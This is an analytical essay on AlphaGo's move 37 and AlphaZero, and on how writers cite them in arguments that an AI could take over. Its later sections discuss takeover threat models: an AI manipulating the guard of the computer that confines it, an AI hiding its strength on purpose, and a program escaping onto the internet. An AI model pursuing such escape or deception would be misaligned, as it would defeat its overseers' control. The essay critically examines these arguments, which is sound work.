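# AlphaGo's Move 37 and Unforeseeable Strategies in Arguments for AI Takeover

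## Move 37, AlphaZero's chess, and how the programs found their moves

Move 37 is the 37th move of the second game between the computer program AlphaGo and the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, played in Seoul in March 2016. Expert commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. Google DeepMind, the AI company that built AlphaGo, then built AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Writers on the risks of AI cite both programs as evidence that an advanced AI could find plans against humanity that people would not anticipate or guard against. How strongly the games support this claim depends in part on what the programs did and how they found their moves.

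### Game 2 of the 2016 match

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who surrounds more of the board wins. A player typically has about 200 moves to choose from, according to a report on the match (Banks, 2016). *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that chess has roughly 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, compared with 250 and 150 for Go (Silver, Huang et al., 2016). That gives about 10^123 possible sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go. These options and sequences make up a game's search space, and no computer can go through all of it in either game.

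Human players rely on inherited rules of thumb, many of which concern how far from the edge to play. Near the edge, a few stones are enough to fence off territory because the edge itself forms part of the boundary. Stones further in secure less territory but have more influence, meaning they have more effect on later fighting nearby. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, cite a saying among players that the fourth line brings influence, the third line territory and the second line only defeat.

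Lee had won 18 world titles. Before the match, AlphaGo had beaten one professional, the European champion Fan Hui, winning all five games in October 2015. It had won the first game against Lee the previous day. In game 2 AlphaGo played black. Lee had just played at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, to stake out that side of the board. AlphaGo answered at P10, on the fifth line and diagonally next to Lee's stone. Go players call this a shoulder hit, a move that presses the opponent's stone towards the edge while building strength on the side of the centre. The computer scientist Ken Regan, who watched the game, gives the move as P10 in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, written during the match. Some accounts give K10, but that is the central point of the board, nowhere near Lee's stone.

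Move 37 looked wrong because it was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, explained that Go players learn from a very young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. A fifth-line shoulder hit invites the opponent to extend along the fourth line and enclose a wide strip of territory. Regan at first thought it was a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side with a stone at Q10. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, thought somebody had relayed the move wrongly, and said that P7, which supports Black's stones in the lower right, would have been more normal.

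Other experts needed time too. Fan Hui, who was watching in Seoul, found the move odd at first and then beautiful. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker, a team member who knew both the game and the program well, was narrating for his colleagues. Marc Lanctot, another AlphaGo developer whose recollections Dharna and colleagues also print, recalls that Baker stopped short and that his colleagues spent the next hour or two debating what the plan might be. Lee had left his chair while his own clock was running, and he used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before he replied. Some retellings combine these two facts. Tapson (2016), in *Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable*, says that Lee left the room for 15 minutes to recover his composure, but the 15 minutes is roughly how long he took to answer.

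Lee did not take the territory on offer at Q10 because he felt that he had to defend the area above, at P11. Late in the game, AlphaGo forced him back two rows on the right side. The shoulder hit also made some of AlphaGo's odd earlier moves useful. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, points to a probe at move 15, much sooner than professionals would have played it, and credits the shoulder hit with making that whole group of stones work. AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory there. Lee resigned after move 211, according to the game records in *AlphaGo*, a page hosted by the Dutch research institute CWI.

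Move 37's contribution to that result is less clear than its fame suggests. Silver said that it "ended up winning the game". Regan disagreed at the time, citing an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. He also noted that Lee, down to one minute per move in the last quarter, seemed to stumble for lack of time. But Lee said after the game that he had never felt he was leading (IBTimes UK, *Google AI outsmarts human champion of Go board-game with 5-0 score*). The American Go E-Journal reported that, according to DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo's own evaluation had strongly favoured it from the middle of the game onwards, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. The move seems sound, since a later engine, KataGo, would also have played it after one preparatory exchange, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)*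 (2019). But one move out of 211 probably did not decide the game.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Chess programs had been looking ahead through moves and replies for decades, and AlphaGo did the same but more selectively. In its match against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Two neural networks made this possible. One narrowed down the moves worth examining, and the other estimated how good the resulting positions were. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training gradually changes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples.

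The policy network gives each legal move a probability before the program looks ahead. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, adjusting the weights at each step to raise the probability of the human player's move. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human move 57.0 per cent of the time. The best result from any other research group was 44.4 per cent.

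The best-known figure about move 37 comes from Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's page on the program, which gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used" without specifying by whom. Since the policy network learned to predict human moves, the figure is best read as its estimate of how likely a strong human player was to choose P10 in that position. It is not the probability that AlphaGo would play there, and it does not measure how good the move was. The estimate is presumably rough, because a network sees few examples of moves that people almost never make. DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4, which helped him to his only win of the match.

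In the next stage, DeepMind made a copy of the policy network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. Each game was scored +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training adjusted the copy's weights to make moves that had led to wins more likely. Moves earned no reward for resembling human play. The trained copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

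The finished program took its candidate moves from the copy that had learned only from human games, because it worked better in that role than the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suppose that this is because human choices spread over a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore began its search from a prediction of what people would play, which also supports reading the 1-in-10,000 figure as the chance that a human would play the move.

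DeepMind used the self-play copy to train the second network, the value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Every position in Go has a definite result if both sides play perfectly, but nobody can compute that result for most positions, so AlphaGo uses the network's estimate instead. DeepMind first tried to train the network on complete human games, and it memorised their outcomes. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and result) was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. AlphaGo's evaluation of positions therefore rested mainly on the results of games between programs, and human play influenced it only indirectly, through the network from which self-play had started.

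Tree search joins the two networks. Starting from the position on the board, the program runs a large number of simulations, each of which follows one line of moves and replies. At every step the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + n(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the move's estimated value so far, calculated as the average result of all earlier simulations that went through it. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus. The bonus is proportional to P(*a*), the policy network's probability for the move, and falls as n(*a*), the number of simulations that have tried the move, increases. N is the total number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

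When a simulation reaches a position at the end of the tree built so far, the program evaluates it twice. The value network gives one estimate, and a much faster but cruder policy gives the other by playing the game out to the end. This policy predicts human moves only 24.2 per cent of the time, but it takes two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network. The program averages the two results and uses the average to update Q for every move along the line. A version with both evaluations won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that lacked one component or another. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

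An example with invented numbers shows how this procedure can promote a move with a policy probability of 0.0001. Suppose a position has only two legal moves, a conventional move A with probability 0.9999 and an odd move B with probability 0.0001. Let c be 5, and let results run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Simulations through A average 0, an even game. Simulations through B, once there are any, average +0.2, a 60 per cent chance of winning.

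| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 9,999 | 9,999 | 0 | 0.04999 | 0.05000 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.225 |
| 20,000 | 9,999 | 10,001 | 0.071 | 0.200 |

The search doesn't try B for nearly ten thousand simulations. Meanwhile, the bonus for A shrinks and the bonus for B slowly grows, and when they cross, B gets a single simulation. The good result lifts B's score well above A's, so every simulation after that goes to B. By the 20,000th, B has the most visits, and the program plays it. If the first simulation of B had gone badly, the search would have returned to A and stayed there for a long time. If A's average had been slightly better than even, at +0.05, the search would not have tried B until about simulation 26,000.

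A low policy probability thus delays a move without ruling it out, unless the delay is so long that the program runs out of thinking time before trying it. Once the search has tried the move, the evaluations count for more and more. The example shows only the logic of the choice, because a real Go position has hundreds of legal moves and Silver and colleagues describe the version that played Fan Hui, five months before Seoul. But that logic fits what DeepMind reported about move 37. The part of AlphaGo that had learned from people gave the move a very low probability, and the search chose it anyway because the positions that followed scored well.

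DeepMind later had Fan Hui write commentaries on AlphaGo's games. One of them, *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, discusses an equally unorthodox 20th move in a game the program played against itself, and bears on whether such moves come from search during a game or from earlier training. Fan attributes the move partly to thinking time, which was one to two minutes per move in that game and five seconds in two others, a difference he calls "night and day". But he also writes that AlphaGo did not invent the move on the spot, and that it was a strategy "fashioned over time through many selfplay games". These explanations are compatible, because self-play had shaped the program's estimates of which positions were good, and the longer search gave it time to find an odd move that led to one of them.

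### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, learned Go only from self-play, without the human games used to train earlier versions. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor to the Lee version.

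Silver described that training in the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce. The program first rediscovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that human players refined over many centuries. Later it replaced some of them with previously unknown sequences of its own. He attributes this to self-play, which keeps trying small variations and adopts whatever works against the current version of the program. Millions of these "micro discoveries", he says, add up to ideas that look creative to people.

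AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess. Crowder (2018), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that it used no opening theory, no endgame technique and no collection of master games. It started from the rules, played 44 million games against itself in four hours, and then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Supporters of Stockfish objected that each program had exactly one minute per move and could not save time on easy moves to spend on hard ones, as engines normally do. This is a reasonable objection to the margin of victory, but it matters less for the claim that a program without human teaching had reached at least the level of the best engines.

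AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so no part of it estimated what a person would play, and there is no equivalent of the 1-in-10,000 figure for its moves. Observers remarked on its style. Crowder found it surprisingly aggressive and "intuitive", closer to Paul Morphy, the great nineteenth-century attacking player, than to Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. He calls himself a mediocre tournament player, so this is an impression rather than expert analysis, but such a style is unsurprising given how AlphaZero learned.

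Attacking chess depends on sacrifices, in which a player gives up a piece for something harder to count, such as open lines towards the enemy king. Beginners learn to count a pawn as one point, a rook as five and a queen as nine, and a sacrifice looks wrong by that count. Older programs such as Deep Blue also evaluated positions with a formula that their programmers had written by hand. A program that learns only from wins and losses is given no piece values. If it usually wins from positions where it is a rook down but has a strong attack, training raises its estimate of those positions, and it will give up the rook to reach them.

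Baker and Fan describe a trade of this kind in one of AlphaGo's Go games, where AlphaGo went against the saying about the second line. Playing black, it placed six stones in a row along that line. This gained only four points of territory at the side and gave White both strength and influence. Baker and Fan write that most players would have rejected the sequence instantly. But it kept White's stones separated, and over the following exchanges AlphaGo wore down White's influence from the top and the bottom until it had a winning advantage.

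In the debate about advanced AI, a takeover means that one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will. People came to cite a board game in this debate because move 37 was a public case of a machine winning with a move that experts had not foreseen. Three days after the match ended, Tapson argued that nobody could expect to manage the worst behaviour of AI systems when people cannot even imagine their probable behaviour.

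## How the moves are used in arguments for AI takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, drew a warning from the match before Tapson did, while Lee and AlphaGo were still playing. Later writers have used the games to support two worries. One is that a very capable AI could take control of the world by means nobody had thought of. The other is that people will leave important decisions to machines whose reasoning they cannot follow.

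### Yudkowsky's essay of March 2016

Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) after game 2 and posted it on Facebook as AlphaGo was winning game 3. He discusses AlphaGo's play as a whole without singling out move 37. He later added a note that AlphaGo's loss in game 4 had partly invalidated the post.

Yudkowsky's first point is that AlphaGo's objective counted only winning, so winning by half a point was as good as winning by twenty. AlphaGo often didn't build the visible lead in territory that people expected of a strong player, because its objective didn't reward one. The boards therefore looked balanced, and professionals thought that the first two games had swung from Lee to AlphaGo at a late stage. Yudkowsky suspected instead that Lee's chances had been shrinking steadily through small errors that the professionals could not see. Hassabis reported that AlphaGo's own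 evaluation favoured it from the middle of game 2, which fits this reading, though it is only the program's estimate.

The professionals also mistook strong moves for errors, which Yudkowsky compares to second-guessing share prices. Prices are sometimes wrong, but anyone who believes they can see by eye which way the market will move is almost certainly fooling themselves. He thinks people should treat a much stronger player the same way. If they think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, they should conclude that they overrated X or underrated Y. This holds even if AlphaGo plays imperfectly, as long as people cannot tell where it goes wrong. Yudkowsky calls this property instrumental efficiency. He infers that the best way to predict a very capable AI is to ask which action would achieve its goal, and to ignore any apparent habits or weaknesses.

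This rule works only if one already knows that the machine is the stronger player. Someone who applied it to a weak machine would mistake blunders for brilliant moves. Lee's defeats were good evidence that the machine was stronger at Go, but they were no evidence about politics or warfare.

Yudkowsky then asks why the professionals failed to see what AlphaGo was doing. One reason he gives is that the program examined more possibilities than they had time for. Another is that they lacked the knowledge to judge a move even after seeing it, which he calls strong cognitive uncontainability. He imagines a person in the 11th century who can consider any number of proposals for cooling a house, but can judge them using only 11th-century knowledge. Evaporating water indoors might seem promising because it resembles sweating, but the plan of an air conditioner would look like nonsense to someone who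 did not know how pressure and heat are related.

Go has simple rules that people know completely, so Yudkowsky thinks it can show this effect only on a small scale. In a more complicated domain whose rules people do not fully know, he expects "even more magic from superhuman reasoning". By magic he means solutions better than any that people could imagine, and that people could not understand even if they knew the AI's exact actions. His example is the brain of a person guarding an AI confined to a sealed computer. Brains are very complicated and poorly understood, so he expects an AI's moves against the guard to look far more like magic than AlphaGo's moves did.

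People would plausibly understand less of a contest in a domain they know less well, and the example supports this claim better than the claim that the AI would do better there. The second claim does not follow from the first, because the AI may also lack the knowledge about brains that people lack. People in the 21st century have air conditioners because earlier generations ran experiments and built machines, and AlphaGo had millions of practice games. Yudkowsky does not explain how a confined AI would get comparable practice against its guard.

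He also draws a lesson about warning signs from AlphaGo, writing that people facing a smarter opponent may not know "that anything is even wrong, until the end". He says the program probably had no model of human players and was not hiding its strength, so its games only looked even because of how people play and judge Go. He expects a capable AI whose goals differ from its makers' to hide its strength on purpose, but he bases this on the AI's incentives, not on the match.

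Yudkowsky also pointed to how quickly AlphaGo improved, going from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee in five months. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that it had taken five months to go from landing one person on Mars to overpopulating it. Rapid progress would leave people less time to prepare, whether or not they had already thought of the strategy the AI eventually used.

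### Suleyman and Harari on alien intelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, tells the story of move 37 in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). In the passages quoted in CleanTechnica's *How "Move 37" Revealed The Perils Of AI*, he concludes that the program had found ideas that the most brilliant players had missed for thousands of years. But the danger he describes is that neural networks are "at present, not explainable", and he calls both AlphaGo and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, black boxes.

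CleanTechnica's article is mainly about the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who discussed Suleyman's account in an August 2024 *Guardian* piece taken from his book *Nexus*. Harari thinks move 37 matters for two reasons. It showed that AI is "alien", because AlphaGo explored parts of the game that millions of people had overlooked for more than 2,500 years. It also showed that AI is unfathomable, because Suleyman's team could not explain how AlphaGo had decided on the move even after it had won.

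The second claim needs some qualification. DeepMind could explain how the search picked a move that the policy network rated as very unlikely. But the team could not say, in terms a Go player would use, why the value network scored the resulting positions so highly. It is just as hard to work out from the network's weights why it rates an ordinary third-line move highly, so the worry about unexplainable decisions would be as serious even if AlphaGo had never surprised anyone.

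Harari applies that worry to democracy. If black boxes make more and more of the decisions that affect people's lives, voters cannot understand or challenge those decisions, and electing a president may become an empty ceremony. In an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine (Edwards 2024, *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*), he says AI might also invent financial devices that people could neither understand nor regulate. In both cases, people could lose control by continuing to delegate decisions to AI, even if the AI doesn't want power or have a plan to get it.

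According to CleanTechnica's summary of the *Guardian* piece, Harari says computers are not yet powerful enough to escape human control completely or destroy civilisation by themselves. He blames the danger on human failings. For example, a paranoid dictator might give a fallible AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, or terrorists might use AI to start a pandemic. Steve Hanley, who wrote the CleanTechnica article, goes further and ends by suggesting that move 37 may have "presaged the fate of the human species".

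Harari has come closer to the takeover argument elsewhere. In 2023 he told an audience that people would be terrified if an alien species were due to arrive in five years, according to Fortune (2023). The aliens might be nice and might cure cancer, but "they will take our power to control the world from us". In a podcast transcript, The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), he warns that AI can invent "dangerous strategies that go beyond our imagination". At a talk in March 2025 he said that AI can invent new military strategies, but he also called it "alien, not evil" (Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025)). The title of another interview, Harari's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, points to the kind of takeover he mostly has in mind, in which AI systems gain influence over finance, media and government as people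 hand those things over. So although he worries about humans losing control of the world, his argument does not depend on AI having a secret winning plan.

Some of his reasoning about unpredictability is also weak. In the podcast he defines AI as something that can learn, decide and invent ideas by itself, and says it is therefore unpredictable "by definition". We cannot infer from a definition how often such systems will surprise people or how harmful the surprises will be.

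Harari gives better evidence when he turns to social media. Companies set their recommendation algorithms to keep users on their platforms longer, and the algorithms learned to promote content that provoked hatred, fear or greed because it did this best. In Myanmar, Harari says, Facebook's algorithms spread conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority and contributed to a campaign of ethnic cleansing that killed thousands of people, although deep hatred of the Rohingya already existed. He believes the company's managers did not foresee this, but he points out that people had long known the power of such content and that nobody at Facebook's headquarters spoke Burmese. Someone who had looked could have seen the problem coming, so the example shows that an unforeseen strategy can do great harm without being beyond human understanding.

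### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, present the takeover argument at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their main claim is that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built, which they regard as an easy prediction. The chapter "We'd Lose" covers how the conflict would go. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, lists some of the objections answered in the chapter, including that an AI is stuck inside a computer, that its weapons would have to be impossible science fiction, and that it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage.

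Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* summarises the chapter. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", and they compare humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns. They also imagine an ancient blacksmith receiving instructions for a refrigerator, an example close to the air conditioner Yudkowsky had used nine years earlier. They sketch several routes an AI might take but say that predicting the actual one is "a hard call". They are much more confident of the outcome than of the method, like a club player who expects to lose to a chess engine but cannot say which moves it will use to win.

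Guns and refrigerators were physically possible long before most people could have imagined them. They are evidence that the real world contains surprises of this kind, which a board game cannot provide. But the Aztecs' invaders arrived with weapons that other people had already invented, manufactured and used in earlier wars. A new AI would have to complete those stages itself, or find people to do it, before it had any such advantage.

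### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. The version that leads from the games to a takeover can be put as four premises:

1. The surprise premise: in Go and chess, machines found winning moves that the best humans had not foreseen.
2. The transfer premise: the real world also holds such moves, and an advanced AI could find them.
3. The planning premise: plans built from such moves would work reliably enough to bring about a takeover.
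4. The defence premise: people cannot guard against a plan they cannot anticipate.

The games are direct evidence only for the surprise premise. Yudkowsky's essay supports the transfer premise by analogy, and the history of technology supports its claim that such moves exist but doesn't settle whether an AI could find them. Go offers little support for the planning premise, because AlphaGo could recalculate after every reply and its opponent could only place one stone at a time. Lee's defeat gives some support to the defence premise, but he had agreed to play to the end under rules that gave him no way to stop the program.

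Predicting a takeover from these premises also requires assuming that the AI has goals opposed to ours and acts on them. The moves do not support this assumption. AlphaGo worked against Lee because one player's win in Go is the other's loss, and DeepMind had trained it to win. Yudkowsky's remark about not knowing that anything is wrong applies to people "placed in an adversarial relation" to something smarter, but it does not explain how they would come to be in that position.

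Yudkowsky and Soares give a separate argument for the assumption that AIs would come into conflict with us. They think that training a system to succeed at tasks gives it drives that its makers neither chose nor understand. The description of their book on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site includes two claims: that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that bring them into conflict with us, and that a superintelligence "would crush us" in that conflict. A review in Lawfare treats as separate open questions how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Even a perfect understanding of move 37 would not help answer the first question.

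DeepMind wanted a program that won, and AlphaGo did, but without the visible lead that people had assumed would come with winning. Yudkowsky takes this as a small example of how a powerful optimiser may discard things that people take for granted. This did no harm in Go, because winning was all that anyone wanted from the program. An AI whose goal left out something people wanted might do damage by unexpected means even if it was not hostile to them, but the game cannot show how likely that is.

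### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who doubt that an AI could take over often ask how it would do it. If nobody can describe a plan that would work, they take this as a reason to think there isn't one. Move 37 is a good reply because it supports the modest conclusion that our failure to imagine a winning plan is poor evidence that none exists.

A little probability theory shows what this means. Let *p* be the probability we would give to the existence of a winning plan before anyone looks for one. If no plan exists, people will certainly fail to find one. If a plan does exist, suppose that they fail to find it with probability *f*. After they have looked and failed, the probability that a plan exists is:

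*pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* is 50 per cent. If people would miss an existing plan only one time in ten, failing to find one is strong evidence against a plan and lowers the probability to 9 per cent. If they would miss it nine times in ten, failing to find one is very weak evidence and lowers the probability only to 47 per cent.

Move 37 is a reason to think that *f* may be high when an AI is much more capable than the people trying to predict it, but it does not show how high. The move became famous because experts missed it, while moves they expected attracted no such attention, so estimating *f* would require knowing how often experts miss an engine's best moves. A high *f* also cannot raise the probability of a winning plan above its starting value. Someone who initially put that probability at 1 per cent would still put it at about 0.9 per cent if *f* were 90 per cent.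 The weak conclusion removes one reason for confidence, but any positive reason to expect a takeover has to come from elsewhere.

There may also be no winning plan to find. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a superintelligence playing chess with only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces. Even an unpractised human would win easily, because the superintelligence has no good move to discover. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, imagines the world's grandmasters jointly playing AlphaZero at one move a day. Its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, but still concludes from chess that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

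The strong conclusion is that an AI that tried to take over would probably succeed. This requires the transfer, planning and defence premises all to hold, so each must be quite likely. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI finds a winning plan, an 80 per cent chance that the plan would work if nobody interfered, and an 80 per cent chance that people would fail to stop it. If each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is 34 per cent. These figures are invented and describe a single attempt. An AI that could try several times might do better, unless a failed attempt alerted people and made the next one harder.

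The strong conclusion is about what would happen if an AI tried to take over, so it does not depend on the AI's goals, unlike the claim that a takeover will probably happen.

| Claim | Weak conclusion | Strong conclusion | Takeover will probably happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise premise | Needed as the example | Useful only as support for transfer | Useful only as support for transfer |
| Transfer premise | Needed only in part: people have not surveyed the real world's options | Needed in full | Needed in full |
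| Planning premise | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Defence premise | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| The AI has opposed goals and acts on them | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The strong conclusion depends less on the surprise premise than the fame of move 37 suggests. If an AI could win just by being faster or better at methods people already understand, the strong conclusion could be true even if no machine had ever played an unexpected move.

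## What "unforeseeable" can mean

According to the defence premise, people cannot guard against a plan they cannot anticipate. But "cannot anticipate" can mean several things, and some of them would hamper a defender much more than others. Discussions of move 37 often run together five notions:

- A surprising move is one that the observer did not expect and that matters to them.
- An unpredictable move is one that the observer could not have named beforehand.
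- A cognitively uncontainable strategy is one outside the set that the observer considered. The term comes from Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), which applies it to agents whose possible strategies we cannot all hold in our own minds.
- A strongly uncontainable strategy is one that the observer would not recognise as a winning one even if somebody showed it to them in advance.
- An inexplicable move is one that nobody can explain even afterwards.

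The table applies these notions to a Go move that a player openly picks at random, a perfect player's moves in tic-tac-toe, move 37, and Yudkowsky's example of an 11th-century reader who sees the plan for an air conditioner.

| | Random move | Perfect tic-tac-toe | Move 37 | Air conditioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | No | No | Yes | The plan no, the cold air yes |
| Unpredictable | Yes | Only as a choice between equally good moves | Yes, for the commentators | Yes |
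| Cognitively uncontainable | No, there is no strategy behind it | No | Partly: the move was legal, but nobody had considered the plan | Yes |
| Strongly uncontainable | No | No | Briefly, for some experts | Yes |
| Inexplicable | No | No | Partly | No |

### Surprising and unpredictable moves

Most unexpected facts don't surprise anyone. Baras and Na'aman give an example in *What Makes Something Surprising?*: nobody would be surprised to learn the exact number of specks of dust on a desk, even though they didn't expect that number. They argue that a fact merits surprise only if it is both unexpected and significant to the person. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) describe surprise in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* as a sign that the observer's model of events has broken down.

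On either account, a random Go move is unsurprising if the observer knows that the player is picking at random. With 200 legal moves, each has a probability of half a per cent, but none of them would change what the observer believes about the player. Move 37 was surprising because it broke a rule that Go players learn as children. A beginner who didn't know the rule would have found P10 no stranger than any other point.

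Surprise is also an unreliable warning sign, because people can see a winning strategy without being surprised if it is far enough beyond what they know. The 11th-century reader who dismisses the plan for the air conditioner would be surprised only later, if someone built the machine and the room got cold.

Unpredictable moves are common and often harmless. In tic-tac-toe, every opening move leads to a draw if both sides then play correctly, so a perfect player can start in any square. The opponent cannot predict the square but can always draw.

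A move that nobody predicted may still have been predictable. Baras and Na'aman imagine someone walking home on their birthday who sees their friends' bicycles outside the building but doesn't realize that a party is waiting upstairs. The party was foreseeable even though the person didn't foresee it. The commentators' reactions show that move 37 was unforeseen. Whether it was unforeseeable depends on what knowledge and effort we count as available. The professionals had minutes to consider the position, and nobody asked a team of them to study it for a week. Someone with a copy of AlphaGo and enough computing power could probably have found the move by running the program.

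### Strategies missing from the observer's list

Everyone watching game 2 could have listed P10 among the legal moves, but the experts had not worked out what would follow from it. Yudkowsky wrote in his essay on the match that AlphaGo's choice often lay outside "the set of moves whose value you were calculating". The 11th-century reader could not even have listed the air conditioner as an option, because they had no concept of such a machine.

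Decision theorists treat these as separate conditions. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) quotes the economist Burkhard Schipper, who calls it nonsensical to say that people give an event zero probability because they are unaware of it. They must have thought of it to give it any probability. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) adds that someone unaware of an event is also unaware of its opposite, whereas someone who thinks an event impossible is certain that it will not happen. The difference matters for defense because guards can check for tunnels they think very unlikely, but not if they have never thought of tunnels. Move 37 resembles the unlikely tunnel, so it is weak evidence about strategies that people have no concept of.

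Even then, people can prepare to some extent. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that we seem to learn which situations are likely to present possibilities we had not thought of. A military planner who cannot name the next new weapon can still expect one and keep forces in reserve.

Whether an agent is uncontainable also depends on where it can act. Yudkowsky writes that a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the board. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable, unless it has options outside the game. He imagines a program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. He expects agents to be uncontainable mainly in rich domains, which are too large and irregular for us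 to search fully.

Strong uncontainability requires the agent to know something that we don't. In Go, this can only be knowledge of the rules' consequences. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the rules of chess determine every possible game, but no mind or engine can follow all their consequences. When a stronger player makes a move that surprises us, we learn something new about those consequences. An expert who doubted move 37 could at least start checking it by playing out the likely replies.

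The 11th-century reader could not check the air conditioner by thinking harder, because the reader does not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands. The machine compresses the gas, lets it lose heat outdoors, and then expands it to cool the room. An explanation and a demonstration would probably convince the reader, which is why Yudkowsky specifies that the reader gets neither. A strategy can thus be strongly uncontainable beforehand and easy to explain later, though the explanation may come too late to help a defender.

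### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

The same page uses Stockfish to show that a player who cannot predict an opponent's moves can still be nearly certain of losing. This seems paradoxical, since a game's moves determine its result.

A simplified case resolves the paradox. Suppose a position offers an engine ten candidate moves, exactly one of which wins, and the observer has no idea which. Suppose also that the engine finds the winning move 99 per cent of the time, and that when it fails, it is equally likely to play any of the other nine. The observer wants to know how likely the engine is to play move 4. There are two ways this can happen:

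- Move 4 wins and the engine finds it: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099.
- Another move wins and the engine plays move 4 by mistake: 0.9 × 0.01 / 9 = 0.001.

The total is 0.1, so the observer gives move 4, like each of the other moves, a probability of 10 per cent. But if the engine plays move 4, the chance that it wins is 0.099 / 0.1, or 99 per cent. If the observer had picked move 4 as a guess, the chance would have been 10 per cent, because a guess, unlike the engine's choice, isn't evidence that the move is good. In a real game the engine also chooses its later moves, which gives it a further advantage.

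Yudkowsky contributed to Arbital, a former online encyclopedia whose article *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you assign probabilities to Deep Blue's options, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your predictions for the two players are identical at every turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

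An unlikely move also has opposite implications depending on which of the two players makes it. If RandomBlue plays a move to which you gave a low probability, it has probably picked a bad move, and your chances of winning improve. Deep Blue plays only the move it rates highest, so when it picks one that you thought poor, you should expect to lose sooner. Whether move 37 was good or bad news for Lee therefore depended on which kind of player AlphaGo was. Regan at first took it for a beginner's move, interpreting it as if RandomBlue had played it.

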